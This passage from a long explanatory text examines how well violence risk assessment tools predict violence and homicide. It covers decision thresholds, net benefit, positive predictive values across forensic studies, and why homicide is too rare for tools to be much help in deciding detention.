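The right-hand side is the threshold probability. If releasing a violent person is four times as bad as detaining a harmless one, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. If it is one and a half times as bad, the threshold is 40%. The two pairs of harm scores in Vrieze's suicide example give thresholds of 0.1% and 31%, so a 1% risk justified admission under the first pair but not the second.

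The threshold applies to each person's own estimated risk, not to the average risk of everyone flagged. Suppose a board with a threshold of 40% considers detaining everyone in VRAG categories 5 to 9. Only 35% of the people in category 5 were violent again, so the board should release them. The PPV for the whole group would still be 48%, because the more dangerous people in categories 6 to 9 raise the average.

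Medical statisticians use a measure called net benefit to compare whole policies at a given threshold:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × threshold odds) ÷ people assessed

The threshold odds are the threshold probability divided by one minus that probability, so a 20% threshold gives odds of 1 to 4. At that threshold, four false positives offset one true positive. The next table compares five policies for the 618 offenders.

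| Who is detained | True positives | False positives | Net benefit at a 20% threshold | Net benefit at a 40% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Categories 8–9 | 31 | 7 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| Categories 6–9 | 114 | 94 | 0.146 | 0.083 |
| Categories 5–9 | 155 | 169 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Everyone | 192 | 426 | 0.138 | −0.149 |

At a threshold of 40%, detaining categories 6 to 9 has the highest net benefit of the five options. Its net benefit of 0.083 is equivalent to correctly detaining about 8 violent people per 100 assessed, with no false positives. At a threshold of 20%, the board should detain category 5 as well. Detaining everyone is better than detaining nobody at that threshold, so a tool is worth using only if it has a higher net benefit than detaining everyone.

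Net benefit can also show when a tool with a high AUC would do harm. If a service applies the tool with an AUC of 0.90 to 100,000 people at a base rate of 0.1%, it correctly flags 57 people and produces 4,995 false positives. At a detention threshold of 20%, those false positives count as much as 1,249 true positives, so the net benefit is negative and the service would do better to detain nobody. If the service only plans to telephone the people flagged, and considers a call justified at a risk of 1 in 200, the false positives count as much as only 25 true positives. Using the tool is then better than calling nobody, and far better than calling everyone.

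### Was a 30% prediction wrong if nothing happened?

Suppose a well-calibrated tool gives a man a 30% risk of violence, and he never harms anyone. His case alone can't show whether the estimate was right or wrong, since about 70 of every 100 people with the same estimate should never be violent. Dawid argues that people should judge probability forecasts by comparing them with outcomes over many cases. If ten unconnected people with a 30% estimate were all nonviolent, that would be mild evidence against the tool, because it would happen by chance about 3% of the time if the estimates were correct. The same result in 100 people would be very strong evidence against it.

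If a board detains the man because of the 30% estimate, he becomes a false positive. The estimate may have been sound, and the decision may have been sound by the board's threshold, but detaining him took away his liberty without preventing any violence.

Whether a better tool could clear more of the people wrongly flagged as dangerous depends on how much of violence is chance. Buchanan describes the usual assumption that certain patients in each group are going to offend and that assessors have merely failed to identify them. He suggests that violence may also be partly random for each individual, so that if events could run again, different patients would offend. This would limit how accurate any assessment could be. In the extreme case, where everyone has exactly the same 30% risk and only luck decides who offends, no tool could achieve an AUC above 0.5 except by chance.

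### Can a group's rate apply to one person?

In 2007, Hart, Michie and Cooke argued that the results of a tool like the VRAG are "virtually meaningless" for judging an individual. They used the 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. In VRAG category 5, 41 of 116 people were violent again, and the interval for the group's true rate ran from 27% to 44%. They then put a sample size of one into the same formula and got an interval of 3% to 91%, which they took to be the uncertainty about an individual's risk. The individual intervals for the other categories were nearly as wide.

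*From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* (Mossman, 2015) quotes two forensic specialists who accepted this argument and advised colleagues not to report estimates of individual risk.

Imrey and Dawid reject calculating a 95% interval for one person's risk by setting the sample size to one. The formula requires a count of people who did and did not reoffend, so at a 35% rate, 0.35 of a person would have to reoffend. It is also unreliable for tiny samples. If the true risk is 20%, the supposed 95% interval from one person contains it only 80% of the time. More fundamentally, the formula estimates the group's rate whatever the sample size, so a smaller sample only makes that estimate less precise and does not turn it into an estimate of one member's own risk.

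Imrey and Dawid distinguish between individual risk, a person's own tendency to offend, and individualised risk, the rate among people who share that person's known characteristics. Risk tools estimate only individualised risk. To show why the usual data cannot reveal individual risk, Imrey and Dawid compare two imaginary populations. In one, everyone has a 60% chance of reoffending. In the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and 40% never will. A researcher who samples two people at random from either population has a 36% chance of finding two reoffenders, a 48% chance of finding one, and a 16% chance of finding none. For samples of any size, the probabilities are the same in both populations if the researcher sees only one outcome per person.

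Repeated observations would separate the two populations. Over five comparable periods, people with fixed fates would do the same thing every time, while most of those with a 60% chance would have mixed results. Doctors can use repeated observations to estimate a patient's own risk of migraine or epileptic seizures, but a court cannot repeatedly release a man to see how often he attacks someone. Imrey and Dawid therefore conclude that an interval for his own risk does not exist in data with only one observation per person, so it makes no sense to call it wide.

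In their later work, Hart and Cooke described the margins of error for individual estimates as "large, unknown, or incalculable". Imrey and Dawid agree that these data cannot supply those margins, but the two sides disagree about whether a decision-maker needs them. Hart and Cooke doubted that a court could admit evidence with such margins. Imrey and Dawid reply that demanding a precise figure for a person's own risk would rule out every method of assessment, including clinical judgement. If courts can tell groups with high rates of violence from groups with low rates, they can reduce both violence and needless detention without knowing which members would have offended.

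Mossman makes a similar case with a betting example. He turns the nine VRAG categories into nine jars of pennies, in which the coins from one mint stand for the people who were violent again. Two sisters record hundreds of draws, then bet on single coins. They can't foresee the next coin, but they can use the record to work out a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the coin is from that mint. If they think 20% of a jar's coins are from that mint, the fair price is 20 cents. Similarly, a board choosing between detention and release has to act on the best available probability, even when it can't be confident of the outcome.

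Some criticisms of these tools remain valid despite the rebuttal. The estimate for the VRAG's top category rests on only nine people. Imrey and Dawid show that pooling information across the categories narrows many of the group intervals, but the usual intervals are too narrow when researchers calculate them from the same data they used to build the tool. A person also belongs to many groups, and Dawid notes that his individualised risk changes with the characteristics an assessor chooses to match on. Matching on more characteristics eventually leaves nobody to compare him with but himself. Two sound tools can therefore give the same man different risks, and a court may have no objective reason to prefer one.

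Better statistics would not answer every objection. Mossman shares some readers' dislike of confining people on the same principles that guide a sensible bet, but he considers this a moral or legal objection that has no bearing on whether the probabilities are precise enough to use.

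## How often do people rated as high risk go on to be violent?

Before researchers had tested many risk tools, American courts twice made states move hundreds of patients out of secure hospitals where staff had held them as dangerous. The moves unintentionally tested psychiatrists' own judgement, and researchers found that most of the patients did not become violent. Structured tools have since done better, but the share of people rated as high risk who become violent still ranges from about 1% to well over half, depending on the group, the follow-up period and the cut-off.

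### Patients moved by court order

In 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Baxstrom v. Herold* that New York had wrongly kept a man in a hospital for the criminally insane after his prison sentence ended, without the jury review available to other people facing civil commitment. The state then transferred 967 patients from its maximum-security hospitals to ordinary mental hospitals. They had spent an average of 14 years in prisons and secure hospitals. The sociologist Henry Steadman helped follow them for four and a half years. He reports in *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* that only 20% assaulted anyone, even counting assaults that caused no injury. Of the 967, 24 went back to a secure hospital.

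If we treat secure detention as a high-risk rating, its positive predictive value (PPV) was 20%, or four false positives for each violent patient. But the patients were much older than when the state first confined them, and most moved to another hospital rather than being released directly. The follow-up is therefore better evidence that the state held many people too long than that psychiatrists misjudged them at the start.

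A similar ruling in Pennsylvania, *Dixon v. Attorney General* (1971), led the state to transfer patients from Farview State Hospital. About 14% of those who later returned to the community injured someone within four years.

Neither transfer included a comparison group of patients whom psychiatrists had considered safe, so neither can show whether the psychiatrists did better than chance. Steadman and his colleague Joseph Cocozza found such a group among New York defendants who were unfit to stand trial. Two court-appointed psychiatrists had rated some of them dangerous and others not dangerous. Among those who returned to the community during the three-year follow-up, police arrested 13 of the 96 rated dangerous (14%) and 11 of the 70 others (16%) for a violent crime. In the first hospital, 42% of the dangerous group and 36% of the other group assaulted someone. Chance could explain both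 differences. The study therefore gave courts no reason to rely on the psychiatrists' ratings, although with so few people it could have missed a modest difference in their favour, of up to about nine percentage points in arrests for violence.

The psychiatrist Harry Kozol and his team in Massachusetts reported more success, mostly with convicted sex offenders. Of the patients they recommended for release, 8% committed another violent offence. Of 49 patients whom courts released against the team's advice, 35% did. Steadman objected that some of the 49 had been free to offend for about 13 months longer, which could explain part of the gap. Even if good judgement explained the whole gap, nearly two-thirds of the 49 were false positives.

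*Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* (1981), a guide for clinicians by the psychologist John Monahan, reviewed this early research and became the standard reference on the subject. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), a death penalty case, Justice Blackmun relied on it when he wrote in dissent that psychiatric testimony about future dangerousness is "wrong two times out of three". That amounts to a PPV of about one-third, which is a poor basis for an execution but can still be better than guessing. In a group with a base rate of 20%, predictions of violence made at random would be wrong four times out of five.

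Later studies of clinicians' judgement found higher PPVs. Zeiss, Fenn and colleagues (1996) followed patients whom clinicians had placed on an extended 180-day commitment as dangerous to others. Over one to five years, 61% of them assaulted someone, compared with 26% of a matched group of 31 patients whose commitment had ended after 14 days. The difference appeared only after the first year, by which time a 180-day commitment would have ended. Zeiss and colleagues also cite research by Lidz and colleagues, in which 53% of the patients whom clinicians expected to be violent had at least one violent incident within six months.

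### Nine tools in 73 samples

By the 1990s, many clinicians had begun to use structured tools instead of unaided judgement. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined results for nine of the most widely used tools, from 73 samples in 13 countries. The samples included 24,847 people according to the text, and 24,827 according to the title. Of these, 5,879 offended during an average follow-up of just over four years.

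Many studies had not published the counts needed to calculate a PPV, so Fazel and colleagues asked the researchers for them. They used 68 of the 251 studies they had found. This could have made the tools look more accurate than they are if researchers with weak results were less willing to share their data. But the results of the excluded studies do not look very different. Offenders scored 0.67 standard deviations above non-offenders in the typical study without counts, compared with 0.74 in the typical study with counts.

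Most of the tools sort people into low, moderate and high risk. Fazel and colleagues counted a moderate or high rating as a flag, because services mostly use these tools to pick out people at higher risk. They analysed the tools in three groups, based on whether each was used to predict violence, sexual offences or any crime.

| | Violence | Sexual offences | Any crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 30 | 20 | 23 |
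| Median base rate | 32% | 17% | 28% |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 88% | 41% |
| Specificity | 36% | 34% | 80% |
| Median PPV | 41% | 23% | 52% |
| Median NPV | 91% | 93% | 76% |
| Median AUC | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Median number needed to detain | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The violence column covers the VRAG, the HCR-20, a tool for adolescents and a tool for men who assault their partners. It includes fewer people than the headline total, since the 30 samples averaged 148 people each. In the middle half of the samples, the PPV ranged from 27% to 60% and the number needed to detain ranged from two to four.

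Applying Bayes' rule to the base rate gives a PPV close to the typical one. If 320 of 1,000 people will be violent, a tool with these accuracy figures flags 294 of them and 435 of the 680 who will not be violent. That is 729 people, nearly three-quarters of the group. The PPV is 40%, within a percentage point of the reported median. Picking 729 people at random would have given a PPV of 32%, so a moderate or high rating adds only eight percentage points.

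A low rating is more informative. Of the 271 people the tool does not flag, 26 (about 10%) become violent, compared with 32% of the whole group. This is why Fazel and colleagues suggest using the tools to screen out people at low risk. They conclude that the evidence does not support using a tool as the only basis for detention, sentencing or release.

The tools for predicting sexual offences had almost the same sensitivity and specificity as those for violence, but their PPV was 23% instead of 41%, mostly because the base rate was about half as high. The tools for predicting any crime had the highest PPV even though they had the lowest AUC. This is partly because their cut-off was stricter, which produced fewer false positives but missed 59% of the people who went on to offend.

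### What happens at a base rate of 4%

A base rate of 32% is typical among people from prisons and secure hospitals who are followed for several years. Fazel and colleagues warn that the PPV will probably be lower in general psychiatry. If the base rate were 4%, 40 of every 1,000 people would become violent. A tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 37 of those 40, and 614 of the other 960. The PPV would be about 6%, and a hospital would have to detain about 18 people to prevent one from becoming violent.

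Real data on patients with schizophrenia closely match this projection. The five-item screen from *A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia* gives one point for each risk factor present. Over five years, Swedish courts convicted 224 of 5,666 patients of a violent offence, a base rate of 4.0%. At the recommended cut-off of two points, the screen had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 36%, almost the same as those of the much longer tools that Fazel and colleagues reviewed. Its PPV was 5.5%.

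The next table shows what stricter and looser cut-offs would have done over the same five years.

| Minimum score | People flagged | Convicted of violence | False positives | PPV | Violent people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,183 | 216 | 4,967 | 4.2% | 8 |
| 2 | 3,683 | 202 | 3,481 | 5.5% | 22 |
| 3 | 1,818 | 138 | 1,680 | 7.6% | 86 |
| 4 | 730 | 64 | 666 | 8.8% | 160 |
| 5 | 196 | 15 | 181 | 7.7% | 209 |

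No cut-off on this screen would identify a group in which most people become violent. Even among the 196 patients with all five risk factors, more than nine in ten had no violent conviction in the next five years. Raising the cut-off from two points to four increases the positive predictive value (PPV) by only about three percentage points, while the number of violent patients missed rises from 22 to 160, out of 224.

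Over one year, the base rate was 0.7%. The screen correctly flagged 41 patients and wrongly flagged 4,245, a PPV of 1%. The NPV was above 99%, but 99.3% of all the patients had no violent conviction that year. Among patients the screen cleared, 0.25% were convicted, about a third of the rate for the whole group. Results were similar among patients whose data the developers had not used to build the screen. Of the 2,288 it cleared in that group, 8 (0.35%) were convicted.

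Guidelines already recommend a full violence risk assessment for everyone with schizophrenia, so the false positives create no extra work. The developers cite a survey in which a structured assessment took an average of 15 hours. At that rate, skipping it for the 2,359 patients whom the screen cleared would save about 35,000 hours of staff time but miss six offenders in the first year. The screen can't clear young men, because being young and male is enough to reach the cut-off.

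### "High risk" covers very different rates

Counting moderate ratings as flags makes the tools look worse at identifying dangerous people. When Fazel and colleagues compared only the people rated high and low, specificity for violence rose from 36% to 72%. That comparison overstates the tools' accuracy because it leaves out the people who are hardest to classify, and a parole board must still decide their cases.

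A more direct check counts only people rated high risk. In 57 samples covering 13,045 people and eight of the same nine tools, an average of 55% of them were violent during follow-up, which averaged about four and a half years. This is considerably higher than the 41% found when people rated moderate were included. Anyone who quotes a PPV for "high-risk" people therefore needs to say whether it includes those rated moderate.

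But 55% is an average of very different results. The share who became violent ranged from 0% to 100% across all samples, and from 33% to 76% in the middle half. Some of this variation comes from the length of follow-up, which was anywhere from less than a month to 16 years. Even as yearly rates, half of the results were below 6.5% or above 19%. For people rated high risk on the HCR-20, the yearly rate ranged from 5% in one sample to 100% in another.

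The most extreme yearly rates are probably artefacts of the conversion, which divides the share of people who were violent by the number of years of follow-up. If 10% of patients are violent in the first month, the yearly rate comes out at 120%, which the researchers capped at 100%. The true share over a year would be lower, because offending is most frequent soon after discharge and the same patients may account for much of it. This problem affects the short hospital studies most and cannot explain all of the variation.

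Some of the remaining variation follows the rate of violence among people not rated high risk, as Bayes' rule would predict. Each additional percentage point in that rate was associated with 7% higher odds of violence in the high-risk group, so a ten-point difference corresponded to roughly double the odds. A clinician who keeps using the published percentage after moving from a violent setting to a calmer one will overstate the risk.

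The odds of violence were 25% lower among people rated high risk by statistical tools than among those rated high risk by structured judgement. This probably reflects where researchers set the statistical cut-offs rather than better judgement by clinicians, because the two kinds of tool rank people about equally well. Among people rated high risk, the odds of violence were also higher in samples with more women. The tools may give too much weight to being male, perhaps because secure hospitals admit only unusually dangerous women, who resemble the men there more closely than women elsewhere do.

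### Evidence from forensic hospitals

Combining studies from prisons, hospitals and different countries may exaggerate this instability. Ogonah and colleagues reviewed only studies of patients discharged from forensic hospitals, a more uniform group. They found 50 studies of 36 tools, with 10,460 patients in 12 countries.

Results for violent reoffending could be pooled for four tools, using only independent studies with at least 100 patients. The HCR-20 version 2 and the VRAG each had an AUC of 0.69, and the Static-99, which was designed for sexual offences, had an AUC of 0.64. The HCR-20's ten items about the patient's history, used alone, had the highest AUC, 0.72. This suggests that the other ten items, which cover the patient's current condition and future circumstances, add little to the ranking. However, the 0.72 is based on three studies, and the margins of error for all four tools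 overlap, so it does not show that the shorter version is better.

The AUC was also fairly consistent from place to place. It ranged from 0.63 to 0.77 in nine studies of the HCR-20, and chance alone could explain the differences. But chance explained very little of the variation in violence rates among people rated high risk. Clinicians in a new hospital can therefore expect the HCR-20 to rank patients about as well as it did elsewhere, but the patients it rates "high-risk" may be violent at a different rate.

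To find that rate in their own hospital, they would need to check calibration, which researchers have rarely done. Most of the 50 studies reported only an AUC, and only nine gave sensitivity, specificity or predictive values. Among those that gave these figures for violence, the PPV ranged from 30% to 74%. Only one study reported calibration, and it tested FoVOx, a tool whose 12 items include age, sex, earlier violent crime and drug use. Marinho and Almeida (2021) note in *Agression and violent behaviour risk assessment* that its developers used data on all forensic psychiatric patients in Sweden. Seena Fazel, one of the reviewers, helped to develop FoVOx, and the reviewers declare this.

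Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies as having a high risk of bias, mainly because of how the researchers had analysed their data, including not checking calibration. They concede that their checklist was designed for general medicine and may be too strict for research on crime. But 19 of the studies had fewer than 100 patients, and small samples help to explain why AUCs across all the studies of violent reoffending ranged from 0.39, which is worse than chance, to 0.86. The evidence on women is especially limited, since only two studies covered women alone, with 71 and 45 patients. Ogonah and colleagues also could not pool results for the newer version 3 of the HCR-20, because the studies published by November 2022 did not meet their criteria.

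PPVs between 30% and 74% can also give a false impression of the risk in the months after discharge. Marinho and Almeida cite rates of violent reoffending between 2% and 8% a year in high-income countries. At those rates, a tool with the sensitivity and specificity that Fazel and colleagues found for violence would have a one-year PPV between 3% and 11%. Over five years, with the base rate of 28.6% reported earlier for forensic patients, its PPV would be about 37%. A board that reads "37% of people with this rating are violent" without the words "within five years" could easily overestimate the immediate danger.

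### Does good care make correct predictions look wrong?

When staff rate a patient as high risk, they usually try to reduce the risk, for example by adjusting medication, arranging closer supervision or delaying discharge. If this works, the patient harms nobody and counts as a false positive, even though the prediction may have been right. Ogonah and colleagues point out that researchers can't tell these cases apart from wrong predictions, and that a tool's measured accuracy will probably be lower wherever staff manage risk. Patients who return to hospital or go to prison for something else also have less opportunity to be violent.

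Extra care for flagged people could lower the observed PPV substantially where the base rate is high. If 62 of every 100 flagged people would be violent without extra care, and care prevents a third of them from being violent, researchers would observe about 41 violent people and report a PPV of 41%, the median that Fazel and colleagues found.

Where the base rate is low, even very effective care could not explain the false positives. In the first year of the schizophrenia study, 41 of the 4,286 flagged patients were convicted of a violent offence. If care had prevented 90% of such convictions, about 410 of these patients would have been convicted without it, giving a PPV of only 10%. Staff were also unlikely to be responding to the flag itself, because the developers calculated the scores from national registers covering 1973 to 2004.

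Fazel and colleagues looked for signs that intervention hides correct predictions by comparing prospective and retrospective studies. In a prospective study, assessors rate people and then follow them, so staff may act on the rating. In a retrospective study, researchers rate people from old files after the follow-up period has passed, so nobody could have acted on that rating. If intervention hides many correct predictions, tools should look less accurate in prospective studies, but Fazel and colleagues found no difference. This is only weak evidence against the effect, because the 12 prospective and 17 retrospective samples for the violence tools were too few to detect a small difference, and patients in the retrospective studies would also have received care from clinicians who noticed the same warning signs.

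How much the effect matters also depends on the decision. A scientist testing whether a tool recognises dangerous people needs to know how many would be violent without any intervention, but a board that can release someone under supervision needs to know how many would be violent despite that supervision. If supervision prevents a third of the violence, 41% in the example above is the right PPV for choosing between detention and supervised release, and using 62% would exaggerate the benefit of detention.

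Unrecorded violence also lowers the measured PPV. In the forensic review, 47 of the 50 studies relied on new offences, so some people counted as false positives may have been violent without the authorities finding out.

### Judging tools as guides to care

Defenders of these tools often say that they are mainly meant to help staff plan treatment, so critics should not judge them as though every high-risk rating led to detention. Fazel and colleagues partly agree. They measured only how well the tools predict, and acknowledge that an assessment may also remind clinicians to ask about problems they can treat. They also prefer structured tools to unaided judgement because others can see how the assessor reached the result.

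Tools for predicting violence have AUCs similar to those of the scores doctors use to predict heart disease and decide whom to treat. The typical violence tool has an AUC of 0.72, while those for the Framingham score, a widely used heart-risk calculator, range from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. But a patient wrongly flagged for heart disease might take tablets he did not need, whereas someone wrongly flagged for violence may stay locked up. An AUC high enough to justify prescribing tablets may therefore not be high enough to justify detention.

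A similar argument took place in the 1970s, when the psychiatrist Louis McGarry answered critics of clinical prediction by asking, "Who could do it any better?" Steadman replied that this was the wrong standard, because laws that allow detention for dangerousness assume a certain level of accuracy, and psychiatrists could be better than everyone else and still fall short of it. His reply applies equally to modern tools when a court uses them to detain someone, but it is much weaker when a nurse uses one to decide whom to see first.

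The case for using the tools to guide care is strongest on hospital wards. *Modifiable risk factors for inpatient violence in psychiatric hospital* cites a review of nearly 70,000 inpatients in which an average of 32% were violent, so the base rate over a whole admission is high. It also cites evidence that short checklists for predicting violence in the next 24 hours perform better than longer, more general tools such as the HCR-20. Far fewer than 32% of patients will be violent on any one day, so many of those flagged as high risk will be false positives. But staff can respond within the same shift, for example by talking to the patient or watching them more closely, and can stop the next day if the score falls.

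For longer-term care, the argument is harder to support. An assessment can guide treatment only if it identifies something that staff can change. The ten historical items of the HCR-20 cover a patient's past, such as earlier convictions, which treatment cannot change, yet they predicted violence about as well as the full tool. Items about current symptoms or drug use might still help staff choose a treatment even if they add little to the prediction, but a high AUC would not show that they do. Fazel and colleagues therefore called for clinical trials to test whether structured assessment reduces violence.

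## Can homicide be predicted?

Violence risk tools mostly predict assaults. When a patient kills someone, however, an inquiry usually considers whether staff could have foreseen that killing. Homicide is so rare, even among people at greatly increased risk of committing it, that a reasonably accurate tool helps staff very little.

### A strong risk factor for a very rare act

People with psychosis are much more likely than other people to kill. In *Schizophrenia and Violence*, Fazel, Gulati and colleagues (2009) combined five studies that compared homicide by people with schizophrenia and other psychoses with homicide in the general population. About 0.3% of the people with psychosis had killed someone, compared with 0.02% of the general population. The pooled odds ratio was 19.5, meaning that the odds of killing were 19.5 times as high for people with psychosis. For violence of all kinds,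 the odds ratios were 4.0 for men and 7.9 for women.

Homicide is rare even among people with psychosis, because the odds ratio of 19.5 multiplies odds of only about 1 in 5,000. About 3 in every 1,000 people with psychosis had killed someone, so a government that detained everyone with the diagnosis would hold about 333 people for each killer (a PPV of 0.3%). It would also miss most killers, because people with psychosis committed only 261 of the 3,260 homicides in the five studies, or 8%.

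Even 0.3% is higher than the risk a clinician would be trying to predict at an appointment, because it covers killings over years of observation. The risk in any one year is much lower. Most of the studies of violence in the review also counted acts committed before the diagnosis, and Fazel and colleagues acknowledge that this exaggerates the effect of the illness.

Other groups have similar homicide rates. In two of the studies, about 0.3% of people diagnosed with substance abuse had committed a homicide. Substance use disorders are three to four times as common as psychoses, so detaining everyone with such a disorder would confine far more people than detaining everyone with a psychosis.

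### Killings of strangers

Killings of strangers by psychiatric patients can lead to changes in the law, and *Homicide of Strangers by People with a Psychotic Illness* (Nielssen, Bourget and colleagues, 2009) gives several examples. After a patient killed Jonathan Zito at a London railway station, an inquiry recommended a formal risk assessment for every patient before discharge from a psychiatric hospital. Ontario introduced compulsory treatment in the community after a patient killed a sports broadcaster, and New York made similar changes after a recently discharged patient killed a young woman.

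Nielssen and colleagues combined seven studies from Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom to estimate how common these killings are. They counted victims as strangers if they had not known the killer 24 hours earlier. They estimated one such killing per 14.3 million people a year, or about four a year in a country of 60 million.

The estimated risk per patient depends on how common the illness is. If 0.5% of the population have schizophrenia, 14.3 million people include about 71,500 patients, and roughly 1 in 70,000 patients kills a stranger each year. If 1% have schizophrenia or a related psychosis, the risk is about 1 in 140,000.

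*Systematic review of stranger homicides by psychotic individuals* (Räsänen, Ojansuu and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 studies of 1,438 offenders with psychosis, who had killed 177 strangers. It estimated that 12.7% of homicides by people with psychosis are killings of strangers, compared with 9.0% in the earlier review. If the total number of homicides stayed the same, the higher share would raise the risk of a patient killing a stranger from 1 in 70,000 a year to about 1 in 50,000.

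The increase is uncertain. The share ranged from 3.4% in a Danish study to 38.5% in a French one, and 42 of the 177 victims were in the French study. Leaving that study out lowers the simple ratio of victims to offenders from 12.3% to 10.2%. The studies also defined strangers differently, and some may have included acquaintances. Räsänen and colleagues think this probably inflated the estimate.

Their review also gives a rate from Finland of 0.022 killings of strangers per 100,000 people a year, or one per 4.5 million. This is about three times the pooled estimate from 2009. The true gap may be wider because, as Ojansuu points out, the pooled estimate included attempted homicides. Even at the Finnish rate, if 1% of the population had a psychosis, only about 1 patient in 45,000 would kill a stranger each year.

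### How many patients would a hospital have to detain?

Ryan, Nielssen and colleagues (2010), in *Clinical decisions in psychiatry should not be based on risk assessment*, calculated what would happen if psychiatrists used a risk assessment tool to prevent homicide. They chose one based on the MacArthur study because they considered it perhaps the best proven tool for general psychiatry. Its developers had tested it on 157 patients over 20 weeks. Of the 55 patients it rated high risk, 19 were violent, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 35%. Of the 102 it rated low risk, 9 were violent. Its sensitivity was therefore about 68% and its specificity about 72%.

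Ryan and colleagues then applied the same accuracy to homicide instead of violence, using a rate of one homicide a year per 10,000 treated patients with schizophrenia. In a service with 10,000 such patients, one of whom will kill within the year, the tool would flag about 2,790 people, with a 68% chance that the killer is among them. Dividing 2,790 by 0.68 gives about 4,100 people flagged for each killer correctly identified. The published figure is 4,117, and the difference is due to rounding.

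To prevent one killing, the service would therefore have to hold more than 4,000 patients for a year in conditions that made homicide impossible. One in every 22,421 patients rated low risk would still kill someone. Homicide is about five times as common among the patients the tool flags, but the risk is so low in both groups that the difference is almost no help to a psychiatrist deciding whether to detain someone.

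The number of people detained to prevent one killing depends on the assumed homicide rate. Nielssen and colleagues mention an older, widely accepted estimate that 1 in 3,000 men with schizophrenia commits a homicide each year, although newer studies suggest a lower rate for treated patients. The older estimate would reduce the number detained to about 1,200.

It also depends on the tool identifying future killers as well as it identifies people who commit lesser violence. A test on 157 patients cannot show whether it does, because a group that small will almost never include a killer. The next table therefore repeats the calculation for two tests with higher accuracy. The last column uses the imaginary 95% accurate test that Livermore and colleagues described in 1968. Each figure is the approximate number of patients flagged for each killer correctly identified.

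| Act within one year | Risk per patient | MacArthur tool | 80% sensitivity and specificity | 95% sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any homicide by a treated patient | 1 in 10,000 | 4,100 | 2,500 | 530 |
| Killing a stranger, higher estimate | 1 in 70,000 | 29,000 | 17,500 | 3,700 |
| Killing a stranger, lower estimate | 1 in 140,000 | 58,000 | 35,000 | 7,400 |

Researchers have quoted an estimate that a government would need to detain 35,000 patients to prevent one killing of a stranger. The table gives the same figure for the 80% test at the lower estimate of risk.

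Ryan and colleagues estimate that the MacArthur tool would flag around 100,000 patients for each one who will kill a stranger. That is plausible for patients already in treatment, who commit fewer of these killings. In the cases that Nielssen and colleagues examined, only 36% of the killers had ever received antipsychotic medication. If nearly all current patients have received it, the tool would flag about 80,000 to 160,000 of them for each one who will kill a stranger.

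Several of the same psychiatrists also considered whether better tools would help. In *The Predictive Value of Risk Categorization in Schizophrenia*, Large, Ryan and colleagues (2011) applied a hypothetical tool, deliberately made more accurate than any real one could be, to known rates of suicide, homicide, self-harm and violence among people with schizophrenia. Even this tool wrongly classified a large proportion of patients as high risk, and critics could not blame poor questions or careless assessors. The result led Large and colleagues to question the whole practice of sorting patients by risk.

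### How killers compare with other patients

A tool designed for homicide might do better if killers differed clearly from other patients. *Homicide by men diagnosed with schizophrenia* (Baird, Webb and colleagues, 2020) looked for such differences in England and Wales by comparing 160 men convicted of homicide between 1997 and 2012 with 542 male patients of the same age who had not killed anyone. All the men had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, had spent time in a psychiatric hospital, and had been in contact with mental health services within the previous year. The researchers sent questionnaires about each man to the psychiatrist responsible for his care or to a colleague.

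Of the 160 killers, 151 (94%) had a history of alcohol or drug misuse, were not receiving treatment as planned, or both. That 94% is the sensitivity of using either problem as a predictor. Staff could not recognise future killers by these problems alone, because most of the men who had not killed anyone also had at least one of them.

The groups differed most clearly in their treatment. Among the killers, 71% were not receiving treatment as planned, compared with 36% of the other men. Used as a test for future homicide, not receiving treatment as planned has a likelihood ratio of about 2, similar to that of the VRAG in the earlier examples. If 1 in 10,000 patients committed homicide each year, a service that flagged every patient not receiving treatment as planned would flag about 5,000 people for each killer it identified.

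Combining risk factors makes the flagged group smaller but misses more killers. Of the 160 killers, 25 (16%) had a personality disorder, substance misuse and a lapse in treatment, compared with 21 of the 542 other men (4%), so having all three raises the odds of homicide about fourfold. A service that flagged only these men would still flag about 2,500 people for each killer and miss more than four-fifths of the killers.

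Some of the differences may also come from how the researchers collected the data. The psychiatrists usually knew which patients had killed someone, which may have affected how they remembered earlier violence or missed appointments. Other results would be dangerous to build into a tool. Men who had delusions or hallucinations at their last appointment appeared less likely to kill than men who did not. Baird and colleagues suspect this is because they drew the comparison group from current or recent hospital patients. A tool that used this result would give patients a lower risk score for being visibly psychotic.

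Nielssen and colleagues compared 42 people with psychosis who had killed strangers with 42 who had killed relatives. Those who had killed strangers were more likely to be homeless and to have a history of antisocial behaviour. But everyone in the study had killed someone, so it cannot show how killers differ from patients who never harm anyone.

### Killers whom nobody has assessed

A risk tool can only help if someone uses it on the future killer. Of the 42 people who had killed strangers, only 11 had been in contact with mental health services in the month before the killing. Even a perfect tool, used at every appointment that month, could have identified at most 11 of the 42.

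Many homicides by people with psychosis happen early in the illness. *Forensic mental health service use in early psychosis*, a 2026 review, cites a meta-analysis in which 38.5% of homicide offenders with psychosis were in this early stage. The homicide rate in this stage was 15 times the rate among people who had already received treatment. If the rate after treatment is 1 in 10,000 a year, the rate in early psychosis is about 1 in 670. At that rate, the MacArthur tool would flag about 275 people for each killer it identified, far fewer than the 4,100 it would flag at the rate after treatment. But many people in early psychosis have not yet reached a clinic.

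Some people who kill while mentally ill have had contact with services but have not received treatment. Räsänen and colleagues describe an Australian study of people whom courts had found not guilty of homicide because of mental illness. About 83% had previously been in contact with mental health services, but only half of those had received antipsychotic medication. Treating more patients early could therefore prevent some killings without anyone having to predict which patients would kill.

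### Forecasting homicide from large records

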